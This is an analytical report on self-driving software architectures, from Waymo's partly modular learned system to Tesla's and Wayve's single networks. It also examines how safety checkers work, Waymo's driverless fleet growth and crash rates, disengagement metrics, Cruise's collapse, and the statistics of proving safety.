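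2. A vision-language model, which can handle both images and text, interprets rare and complicated scenes from the cameras. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes around it may be clear, but this model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.
3. A world decoder receives the output of the other two. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, and generates possible paths for the car along with signals for checking them.

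The decoder receives embeddings as well as objects, so it is not limited to the categories that engineers chose. An embedding could distinguish a barrel from a stopped car even if nobody had added a field for the difference. The decoder also handles both prediction and planning, which removes the boundary between them that Hawke and colleagues criticised most convincingly. The system is trained end to end, meaning that training uses errors in the decoder's output to adjust the two earlier parts as well as the decoder.

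Waymo's system still explicitly represents objects, their attributes and the elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these representations to check planned paths while the car is driving, to build simulations and to score the software's driving in training.

The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce what the large "teacher" networks do, a process called distillation. The student in the car has the same general structure. A separate validation layer then checks every path the network proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), this layer also uses AI and tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws. The same post calls the HD map a "prior", one more input alongside the sensors, which helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads.

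Part of Waymo's training resembles DAgger. Software called the Critic flags poor driving by the driverless cars, and Waymo generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data. Waymo also trains its driving system by trial and error in simulation.

Waymo reached this design gradually. In 2018 its researchers built ChauffeurNet, an experimental planner that learned by imitation, but it drove worse than Waymo's planner at the time, which mixed machine learning with hand-coded rules. Later, when Waymo was already running driverless cars around the clock, Dmitri Dolgov, now its co-chief executive, said in a talk reported by Scale AI that the company had always tried to use machine learning in every part of the stack. In October 2024, Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* still described the car's work as perceiving, predicting and planning, and used the name "Waymo Foundation Model" for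 a next generation of models that would combine driving data with the general knowledge of language models.

None of these accounts gives a date when the last hand-written rule left the planner, or confirms that it has. Waymo has also been vague about its research on a single network. It published a paper on EMMA, a model built on Gemini that turns camera images directly into a planned path. When a journalist asked whether EMMA was in use, the company hedged and replied that pure end-to-end models "aren't enough", according to Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*

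### Single networks at Tesla and Wayve

Tesla's software already relied heavily on learned networks before the company called it end-to-end. In *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote*, Ashok Elluswamy (2023), who leads Tesla's AI team, described separate networks for three tasks. One divided the space around the car into small blocks and predicted which were occupied, without having to identify what was in them. The others traced lanes and predicted the movement of vehicles and pedestrians. He said a network could also do the planning, as "one more task".

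Version 12 of Full Self-Driving made that change, replacing more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city streets with a single end-to-end network, according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Elon Musk said during a demonstration that version 12 had no explicit code for roundabouts, unlike version 11, InsideEVs reported. In the same demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop. Urmson expected this fault in a network trained on human driving.

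Tesla kept the old code for highway driving until the end of September 2024, months after it had moved city driving to the neural network, according to Fortune (2025). For much of that year, a Tesla therefore used one design on city streets and another on highways, even on the same trip.

Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, gave Tesla's reasons for replacing its modular system with a single network. The modular system had been easier to debug, but its engineers struggled to write human preferences as code. In one example, a large puddle covers the car's side of a two-way road, and driving round it means entering the oncoming lane, which is normally a bad idea. A rule-based planner has to assign a penalty to each option, and the penalty for entering the oncoming lane depends on how far ahead the car can see. Elluswamy also argued that the interface between perception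 and planning loses information, especially about uncertainty, and that a single network produces an answer in a more predictable amount of time.

Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes two recordings of a car meeting birds in the road. In one, the car waits for a line of chickens to cross. In the other, it backs up and drives around some geese that are standing still. Elluswamy attributes the difference to subtle cues such as the movement of the birds' legs, and asks whether a modular team would have to build a "chicken leg detector". It would be absurd to add a field for legs to a hand-defined interface, but an embedding could carry the same cue between two modules. The example is therefore a good argument against hand-defined interfaces, but a weak argument against dividing the system into modules. Tesla also selected the videos, and they come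 with no count of how often the car gets such scenes wrong.

Tesla's network receives video from eight cameras, the car's speed and other motion data, sound, and navigation instructions. Futu News's translation of a post by Elluswamy also lists maps, though Tesla does not use HD maps. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of this input comes to about two billion tokens, the small units into which a network divides its data. The network outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn accidental patterns, the problem that de Haan and colleagues studied. Tesla's main remedy is to choose the training data carefully. Every day, its customers' cars record about 500 years of driving, or 4.4 million hours, which is nearly ten times the whole dataset in Waymo's scaling study. Almost all of this driving is uneventful, so Tesla uses triggers and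 small networks to pick out rare events.

The network can also output objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and written explanations. These outputs help with training and debugging, but the car does not need them to drive. Version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, has a new vision encoder that the company also uses in its robotaxis and humanoid robots. Even this single network therefore has at least one identifiable part. Tesla says the upgrade made critical interventions 25 times rarer, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company did not disclose the starting rate.

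Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, similarly told Auto Express that one network turns sensor readings into driving actions without first building a full description of the surroundings. But Kendall told Sequoia Capital that more data alone would not get rid of hallucinations, meaning confident errors such as reporting an object that is not there. He said Wayve had to design an architecture that was safe as well as learned. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the company has published little about what the sub-system does.

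### Guardrails, arbiters and fixed safety rules

General Motors places more structure inside the system. In its design, which Agarwal calls compound AI, the learned planner takes embeddings from shared encoders and readable tracks and maps from perception decoders. Guardrails then check the planned path for physical feasibility, drivable space and safety margins. The tracks and maps also provide rewards and penalties during training, such as a penalty for a path that would hit a tracked object.

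Agarwal argues that guardrails around a single network are not enough, because they may block a bad path but don't show engineers why the network proposed it or reduce the data it needs. His comparison rates each kind of design from low to high but gives no measurements. He also presents compound AI as a solution for "99% of everyday autonomous driving" and leaves the other 1% to separate research, although the dispute over new situations is largely about that 1%.

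Nvidia, which sells computers and software to carmakers, runs two planners side by side, according to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored Nikkei Business report on an industry conference in Japan. A classical stack and a "reasoning stack" each produce a path, and an arbitration layer picks one in real time. The reasoning stack comes from Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 34 billion parameters that works through a scene in steps and can explain its decision in words. Nvidia shrinks the model to about 2 billion parameters for use in a car.

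Mobileye also combines learned parts with fixed rules. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model contains basic safety principles that, in the company's view, software does not need to learn, and its REM map comes from data that customers' cars collect. Mobileye describes the sensors, map and algorithms as overlapping layers that can compensate for one another. A newer part, a slow reasoning system, handles social situations. According to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, it may signal the planner to be more cautious or avoid overtaking, while the planner still calculates the car's path. Waymo's vision-language model has a similar advisory role.

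Mobileye's most interesting objection to single networks is that they still require work that doesn't appear in the finished software. To keep a network from learning to roll through stop signs, for example, someone has to remove the bad examples from its training data or reward the good ones. Mobileye concludes in its investor slides that end-to-end training moves the hand-written "glue code" offline, from the car to the preparation of the data. Tesla's triggers for rare events fit this description, since engineers still have to decide which events count as interesting. A mistake in a rule that selects data is less serious than a mistake in one that drives the car, because it does not directly control the brakes. But the labour that critics of the classical stack complain about may shrink less than one would expect from the deletion of 300,000 lines of code.

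### Autoware's plan and what it has released

Autoware is open-source driving software, so outsiders can compare its plans with its code. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* lists the faults of the traditional stack in terms much like Wayve's, including trouble with unseen scenarios and with negotiated manoeuvres such as merging. It then sets out a replacement in four steps:

| Step | What changes | Status in version 2.0.0 |
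|---|---|---|
| 1 | A learned planner replaces the rules, but still receives boxes, traffic-light states and an HD map | Available as an option |
| 2 | Learned perception and planning train together, with an interface between them | No complete stack, though many perception modules already use learned models |
| 3 | One network does everything, with no explicit objects or lanes | An experimental model that the default setup does not start |
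| 4 | Separate perception modules and a "safety guardian" check the single network | No complete stack. A library for rejecting bad paths exists, but the release does not start it |

Autoware still uses the rule-based stack by default in version 2.0.0, although someone who read only the roadmap would think it was an end-to-end project. Commercial developers' cars may differ from their diagrams in a similar way, but outsiders can't check.

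The plan also removes the explicit objects in the third step and restores some in the fourth. Its designers expect a single network to be hard to debug and validate, and prone to copying drivers who ignore stop signs. The network uses cameras, and they want the safety modules to use lidar and radar instead, so that fog or glare is less likely to make both fail.

### The surviving parts

The table compares the systems on the four features that "modular" can refer to. It relies on the developers' descriptions, some of which give little detail.

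| Developer | Functions | Interfaces | Planner | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Three large learned parts and a separate checker | Learned, with readable objects alongside | Learned, then checked | HD map as one input |
| Tesla | One network, with objects as optional outputs | Learned | Learned | Navigation map, no HD map |
| Wayve | One main network and a safety subsystem | Learned | Learned | No HD map |
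| General Motors | Encoders, perception decoders, planner and guardrails | Learned, with readable tracks alongside | Learned, within hand-set limits | Map elements decoded from sensors; use of HD maps unclear |
| Nvidia | Two parallel stacks and an arbiter | Probably hand-defined in one stack, learned in the other | One classical, one learned | Unclear |
| Mobileye | Overlapping layers | Mixed | Learned parts with fixed safety rules | Crowdsourced map |
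| Autoware 2.0.0, default | Separate modules | Hand-defined | Rules | HD map |

Only Autoware's default setup is a fully classical stack. Waymo still uses an HD map, separate components and human-readable objects, but its planner no longer depends on those objects alone. Its driverless cars can therefore provide evidence about a partly modular, heavily learned system, but not about the kind of software that won the Urban Challenge or about a single neural network.

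### Why developers gave up rule-based planners

This history may show that the classical planner had reached its limit. Motional, a robotaxi developer, says its own planner's rules conflicted and interacted in unforeseen ways, which made debugging harder and held back deployment at scale. After buying Lyft's self-driving division, Woven Planet wrote more cautiously in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Woven by Toyota) that hand-crafted rules "may be limiting the speed and scalability" of development. Even Waymo, which defends structure, describes the early industry's many small modules as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale.

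These accounts deserve some weight because companies with different sensors, maps and business plans all replaced their planners, which is expensive and risky. Waymo did so even though it already had driverless cars on the road.

A company may abandon a design that is still improving because another has started to improve faster, and the simulation results show that learned planners became much better in these years. The complaints about conflicting rules and difficult debugging match the problem Wu and colleagues described, where each repair causes new faults, but neither Motional nor Waymo reports how many new faults an average repair caused. Their accounts support the claim that a large rule-based planner becomes slow and expensive to extend, but they do not establish that it could never have become good enough.

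Waymo had a reason to criticize its own past, because rivals' supporters had been portraying its software as an outdated collection of rules. The criticism looks like an admission against interest, but this motive may make it less credible than one.

### Whether structure makes a system easier to validate

In its August 2026 post, Waymo argues against pure end-to-end systems, which it defines as systems that take in raw pixels and directly output steering commands. It warns that engineers cannot easily tell how such a system reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that such systems fall short of Waymo's safety standard when they operate at its scale. He added that even the largest AI models hallucinate, and that a car cannot refresh and try again when that happens.

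One part of the argument concerns testing before the car goes on the road. If the encoder outputs a list of objects, engineers can compare the list with what was really there, without judging the whole drive. Bagnell made the same case for testing traffic-light recognition separately at Aurora.

In a classical stack, this test covers everything the planner receives from perception, but in Waymo's design it covers only part, because the decoder also receives embeddings. An embedding can therefore cause a decoder error even if the object list is perfect. Waymo and General Motors have accepted this to avoid losing information at the interface, so they don't get the full benefit of testing each part separately. The weakness is greater with Tesla's optional outputs, because the network may correctly report a pedestrian when queried and still plan a path that doesn't account for that person.

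The other part is checking paths while the car is driving. Suppose a learned planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 decisions, and a checker catches 99% of dangerous paths but wrongly rejects one safe path in 1,000. Dangerous paths then get through only once in a million decisions. But the checker rejects about 11 paths in every 10,000, about ten of them safe, so what the car does after a rejection matters a great deal. Uber suppressed hard braking in 2018 because it feared false alarms of this kind.

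The hundredfold gain also requires the planner and the checker to make different mistakes. Waymo says the explicit objects used for checking come from the same model that plans the path. If half the dangerous paths arise because the encoder missed an object, and the checker relies on the encoder's list, the checker will miss that half too. Dangerous paths would then get through about once in 20,000 decisions, fifty times as often as if the mistakes were different. Waymo calls its checker independent but has not explained whether the checker has its own perception. Autoware's planned safety modules would be more clearly independent because they would have separate sensors.

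Checks based on explicit objects have another limit, which is a milder form of the old interface problem. The narrow interface no longer limits the planner, but it still limits what the checker can detect. For example, a path into floodwater may hit no object on the list and break no traffic law. The checker can reject that path only if someone has given it a way to represent deep water.

A good path can also look like a bad one in an unusual situation. Tesla's route round the puddle crosses into the oncoming lane, so a strict rule against doing that would block it. Nvidia's arbiter has the same problem whenever its two planners disagree. If a police officer waves the car through a red light, the classical stack may propose waiting while the reasoning stack proposes going. Always choosing the cautious path would leave the car no better at such junctions than its classical stack, while deferring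 to the reasoning stack would give up much of the classical stack's protection. To choose well, the arbiter has to take into account that a police officer's signal overrides the light.

Tesla instead tests the behaviour of the whole system. Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest of the company's three main problems; the other two are the size of the input and the difficulty of debugging. Tesla trained a second network to generate what the cameras would show after each steering or pedal action, and connected it to the driving network. Engineers can use this simulation to test new software in a situation that an older version handled badly, or to make a nearby car cut across the path. These tests do not require a list of objects, and they measure how the car drives, which is what passengers and pedestrians care about.

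Testing in a generated world depends on how accurate that world is. In one replay that Elluswamy showed, the new software correctly kept away from a pedestrian with a dog, but a stop sign from the original scene had disappeared. He said the sign was not the important detail, which was fair for that test, but it would have been essential in a test of junctions. The simulating network also has the fewest examples of rare situations, so its errors may be worst in the situations developers most need it to simulate.

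Waymo argues more convincingly for some independent check and some readable output than against its rivals, because few developers defend the "pure" system it describes, though Tesla comes close. Wayve has a safety subsystem, and in 2021 Hawke and colleagues had already allowed for interpretable safety systems and classical control. Axios notes that Waymo also gains if regulators adopt its standards, because newer companies would have to match testing that took Waymo more than 15 years.

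### Timothy B. Lee's case for convergence

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that these differences matter less than the companies suggest. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he writes that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all now train large networks end-to-end, basing them on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He says that without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's system would closely resemble the other two. He suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the story of a radically new approach. He expects Wayve to add parts that are easier to test, if it has not already done so, because he thinks any company that puts a large network in a car will find it slow, prone to errors and hard to debug.

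Two of Waymo's leaders support parts of this view in the article. Dragomir Anguelov, its head of research, says "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture, so a system can have modules and still be trained as a whole. Waymo has learned to prefer a few large components, but he says there is "no consensus yet" on whether a single component would be better. Dolgov agrees with Tesla about hand-made interfaces, saying nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. But he calls single networks easy to start with and "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

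At the conference in Japan, Yuji Fujita of the consultancy PwC said that the mainstream approach had become a hybrid, in which rules set safety limits and end-to-end networks judge the situation. The Japanese developer Turing, by contrast, told the same conference that it uses one model to turn camera images into driving controls, and demonstrated it in Tokyo traffic and on snowy roads.

Lee is right that the rivals' planners and training methods have become more similar. Waymo merged its modules, while Wayve and others added safety systems to single networks. His thought experiment is less convincing. Waymo's encoder supplies the explicit objects that Waymo's checks and simulations use, so removing the encoder would also remove much of what the company relies on to show that the car is safe. The companies also still differ widely on HD maps and lidar, which affect how much work a new city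 requires and what the car can detect in fog, regardless of the network's design.

Waymo told him little about how its encoder represents objects, so he guessed at the method from one of the company's research papers. He could find no explanation of Wayve's safety subsystem.

Removing one part of a system and measuring the effect, which is called an ablation, would give stronger evidence than any of these descriptions. Waymo could run its software on the same simulated scenes with and without the explicit objects, then with and without the validation layer, and report collisions and needless stops for each version. General Motors could do the same with its guardrails. Waymo has evidently run tests of this kind on its sensors, because Thirumalai told Axios that removing one or more types of sensor made visibility far worse, but he gave no figures. Tesla used one design in cities and another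 on highways for a year, but the roads differ so much that a comparison of the two designs would have been hard to interpret. The nearest public equivalent to such an ablation is still Janssen and colleagues' simulation of an older network with and without a rule-based layer.

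## The record of driverless fleets

No developer has published an ablation of a complete driving system, but several now run taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Their record is a more direct test of technical scalability than that of supervised cars. A supervised car can drive in a new city on its first day because a person is there to catch its mistakes, whereas a driverless car has to drive well enough for deployment before it carries anyone.

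Waymo has the longest public record of any driverless fleet. Its software relies heavily on machine learning but is still partly modular, so its growth is a test of whether a system can expand to new places while keeping part of the classical structure.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles in February 2023. The total was 7.14 million by the end of October 2023, according to Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles. The later totals below come from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), Waymo's safety web page, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

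| Date | Driverless miles so far | Average added per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million | – |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 0.7 million |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 3.3 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 8.8 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 14.6 million |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 16.7 million |

Monthly mileage rose about twentyfold between 2023 and the end of 2025, then seems to have levelled off. At least part of the levelling is because Waymo's totals leave out some of the cities where it operates. The December total covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The June total adds only Atlanta and omits cities such as Dallas, where Waymo opened in February.

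Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a breakdown that Bloomberg compiled in September 2026:

| Area | Cars | Service area, in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta and Miami | Over 200 each | About 100 each |
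| Nashville and Dallas | About 100 each | 60 and 50 |
| Orlando and Houston | Over 50 each | 60 and 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Dozens each | 50 to 60 each |

The total is at least 3,800 cars, about two-thirds of them in the three largest fleets. More than half the areas on the list have about 100 cars or fewer, so counting cities makes the expansion look more even than it is.

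But the service areas are growing quickly. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about 16% of the area in the table. By then the company was operating 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To reach 8,000, it would have to add about as many cars in ten weeks as it had put on the road until then.

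Waymo gives more than half a million paid rides a week. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator counted 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month nationwide is probably too high, because it includes 1.4 million in the Bay Area alone, roughly the monthly average for all of California that summer.

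### From first tests to open service

Waymo began testing around Phoenix in 2016 and opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, more than four years later. It announced its move into Tampa in November 2025 and opened to everyone there on 14 October 2026, less than 11 months later.

The last stage, from invited riders to open access, has also become shorter. In Dallas, it took almost six months, from February to 4 August 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Waymo began admitting people from its waiting lists in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It opened the service to everyone in San Diego and Tampa six weeks later (Waymo, *From the road*, post of 14 October 2026).

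Expansion has sped up, but these dates are only a rough measure of how well the software generalises. Phoenix was the first city, where Waymo had to learn to run a taxi service as well as to drive. Tampa's service area is only 50 square miles. The Lyft group complained in 2021 about the person-years of re-tuning in each new location, and the dates don't show how many engineers worked on Tampa during those 11 months.

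The acceleration is also hard to tie to a change in software. In October 2024 Waymo still described its large combined model as the next generation, and by December 2025 it described a system built from three large networks. But monthly mileage in the period from late 2023 to January 2025 was already nearly five times the earlier level, and it grew more than fourfold again by the end of 2025. The new software may have helped with the later growth, but the earlier growth began without it. Waymo also changed its design gradually, so no single date separates mileage under the old design from mileage under the new one.

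### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in four steps:

1. It takes its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require, which include even minor contact.
2. It calculates a human crash rate from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It adjusts that rate to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
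4. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

The results through December 2025, in crashes per million miles, were:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | 83% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 92% fewer |

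These rates include crashes that were the other driver's fault. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 10 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 262. The advantage was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 57 against an expected 102. Carscoops reports that by June 2026 the reduction was 95% for serious crashes and still 82% for injury crashes.

The figure for serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars had about three by December 2025, compared with about 38 expected from human drivers. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but one or two more crashes would noticeably change the percentage.

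An independent study estimated a smaller but still substantial reduction in crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates between 2021 and 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own result.

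Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small (Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026)). Waymo's own comparison finds 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes and use different benchmarks, so they don't contradict each other, but the size of Waymo's advantage clearly depends on the measure.

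The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury.

Empty cars can't explain most of the difference between Waymo's injury crash rate and the human rate. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider. Even if that share applied to all of Waymo's miles and only people inside its cars were ever injured, a fleet that always carried someone would have an injury crash rate of 0.71 ÷ 0.521, or about 1.36 per million miles, which is still 65% below the human rate.

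The human benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles sober or impaired drivers cover, so it can't calculate a separate rate for sober drivers. Its data up to December 2025 came from cities with little snow. Denver, where Waymo opened its service in September 2026, will provide its first long record of driving in snow.

None of this shows whether newer software is safer than older software. In the first 7.14 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark of the time. That rate reflects only about three crashes, so the true rate could have been from about 0.1 to 1.2. The later rate of 0.71 is well within that range. Waymo pools all its software releases because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to compare.

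The comparison shows that a partly modular system has driven well enough within its operational domain to carry the public without a driver, which settles part of the argument about deployment.

### Tesla, Wayve, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

No fleet driven by a single network has matched this record yet, and the critics' case would be much stronger if one had. Wayve's public rides in London are still supervised. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026) says it was testing a driverless service a year later. Stumpf judged in October that Tesla was not close to Waymo's scale.

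Tesla's customers drive far more miles with its software than Waymo's taxis drive, but a human driver supervises those miles. If the network misses a red light and the driver brakes, the trip adds to the mileage and not to the crash count. The crash rate of these cars therefore measures the software and the driver together, and a serious fault could stay out of it for years if drivers are attentive.

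Zoox, an Amazon company with a purpose-built robotaxi, also runs a driverless service in the United States. The IIHS researchers found 89 police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Waymo, 50 from Cruise (General Motors' robotaxi company) and 10 from Zoox. But mileage was available only for Waymo, according to Carrier Management (2026), so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other two, and the counts alone don't show how the three companies' safety compares.

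Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in China. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, so large-scale service is not limited to one company or country. But ride counts don't measure how often the cars crash, and these companies have not published a comparison with human drivers as detailed as Waymo's.

### Checking the predictions

*Autonomy 2.0*, a 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues, made the most testable forecast. It described the growth of testing in California between 2018 and 2022 as the limit of what the classical design could achieve, and concluded that the industry was "still years away from serious commercial operations". If mileage in the state had kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached 12.5 million miles a year in 2026. Waymo alone drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026.

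The older figures cover test driving by many companies, while the newer one covers a single company's taxi fleet. The forecast was still badly wrong about how soon commercial service would arrive. Waymo's driverless cars had driven more than 7 million miles within months of the paper's appearance.

Waymo was already combining learning and structure when the paper appeared, so the California totals never measured the performance of a purely classical stack. This complicates one possible defense of the paper, which is that it predicted stagnation for the classical design and that the industry grew because it moved away from that design. Waymo's move to a learned planner does fit that defense.

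By the same paper's calculation, a physical test car covers about 3,000 miles a year. Waymo's California cars now average roughly 5,000 miles a month. The old figure was low mainly because companies used their test cars so little, and running a taxi service increased the mileage without requiring a new architecture.

Hawke and colleagues at Wayve predicted in 2021 that a learned driver would move to new places easily and that no classical stack could. Wayve has since driven in hundreds of cities with a supervisor, which supports the prediction about learned drivers for supervised driving. The prediction about classical stacks is harder to judge because Waymo gave up the rule-based planner but kept other parts of the classical design. Waymo's spread to 15 metropolitan areas is strong evidence that the parts it kept don't prevent expansion, but it is little evidence about hand-written planners,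 which the Wayve team had good reasons to criticise.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

The 2023 forecast also relied on California's yearly count of disengagements, which depends on where companies test. Suppose a company drives 100,000 miles on quiet suburban streets and its test drivers take over once every 10,000 miles, so it reports 10 disengagements. The next year it drives the same distance in a crowded city centre, where they take over once every 1,000 miles, and it reports 100. The count is ten times higher, even though the software may have improved.

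Companies also give their test drivers different instructions. One may tell them to take over whenever they feel uneasy, while another tells them to wait until a collision seems likely. A driverless car has no driver to disengage it. The reports also cover only testing, so a company that moves its best cars into a commercial driverless service removes their miles from the count.

Raw totals can be misleading, as requests for remote help show. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. That is about 80 times the 2,000 or so disengagements a year that Wu and colleagues found discouraging, but the fleet completed 4.08 million rides in those three months. A useful measure needs the number of miles driven, a consistent definition of failure and a record of how serious each failure was.

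### Cruise, costs and permits

The collapse of Cruise involved safety engineering, unit economics and regulation, none of which Hawke and colleagues consider the main obstacle to scale. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's permits, in part because regulators believed Cruise had not been open about the dragging.

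In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. A software failure set off these events, but Cruise's conduct towards regulators and GM's willingness to keep funding it also decided the outcome. Those two factors would have mattered just as much if Cruise had used a single neural network.

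Waymo has had more patient owners and lenders. In September 2026 it arranged $5 billion in debt to pay for expansion, according to Stumpf, who notes that a taxi service also needs remote staff, depots, cleaners and chargers. Waymo is introducing a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, and had about 300 in service in August (ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026)). The cheaper vehicle fits the Wayve team's expectation that hardware costs would fall with volume. But someone has to pay for the cars before volume lowers their cost, which Cruise's owner decided not to do.

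Demand may also limit growth. Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. Its cars now travel nearly as far without passengers as with them. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or that a pause in freeway service may have left cars in the wrong places. If the fleet did outgrow demand, better software would not have led to more rides that quarter.

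Remote help looks like a smaller burden. Waymo's fleet needed it about once every 200 miles, while the Boss team's estimate for its own robot works out to about once every 18 miles on a much easier course. If each request took a worker five minutes, Waymo's more than 2,000 cars in California would need about 150 hours of work a day. But the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so the work will grow with the fleet unless the cars start needing help less often.

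Waymo has added hundreds of square miles in a week while relying on HD maps, though preparing those maps may have taken much longer. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that better AI does not remove the need for HD maps. Waymo's total service area is still not much larger than Rhode Island, so its record does not show how much it would cost to map a whole country and keep the maps up to date.

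Permits affect timing more visibly. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to parts of 18 counties in mid-August 2026. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported on 21 August that Waymo had final approval for San Diego, and Waymo began admitting riders there less than two weeks later. It had evidently prepared the service before it could legally open. But it opened in Tampa and Denver at the same time, so the date may also have suited its own schedule.

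Software faults caused delays, and so did regulation. Waymo suspended freeway driving for more than two months in 2026, and California barred it from the state's freeways again in November after its cars entered closed construction zones. In those cases the software was at fault and the regulator was responding to its performance, as Hawke and colleagues expected regulators to do.

### Why proving safety takes so long

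A driverless car can be safe long before its developer can prove it. If serious crashes happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

P(no crashes) = e^(−r × n)

This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. A developer that drives that far without an event can therefore say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below r. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

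The table applies it to the human crash rates from Waymo's comparison. The figure for deaths is a rough national estimate based on about 100 road deaths a day and 3.2 trillion miles driven a year. Each car is assumed to drive 5,000 miles a month.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars | Time for 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.90 | 0.77 million | 6 to 7 weeks | About a day |
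| Airbag crash | 1.63 | 1.8 million | Nearly 4 months | 3 days |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.22 | 14 million | Over 2 years | 3 weeks |
| Death | 0.011 | About 260 million | Over 40 years | 13 months |

A fleet of 100 cars in a new city can quickly produce evidence about minor injuries, but not about deaths. Waymo therefore cannot statistically prove its safety separately in each of its 14 or 15 areas. It has to argue that what it learned in Phoenix also holds in Tampa, and the strength of that argument depends on how similar driving in the two cities is for its software.

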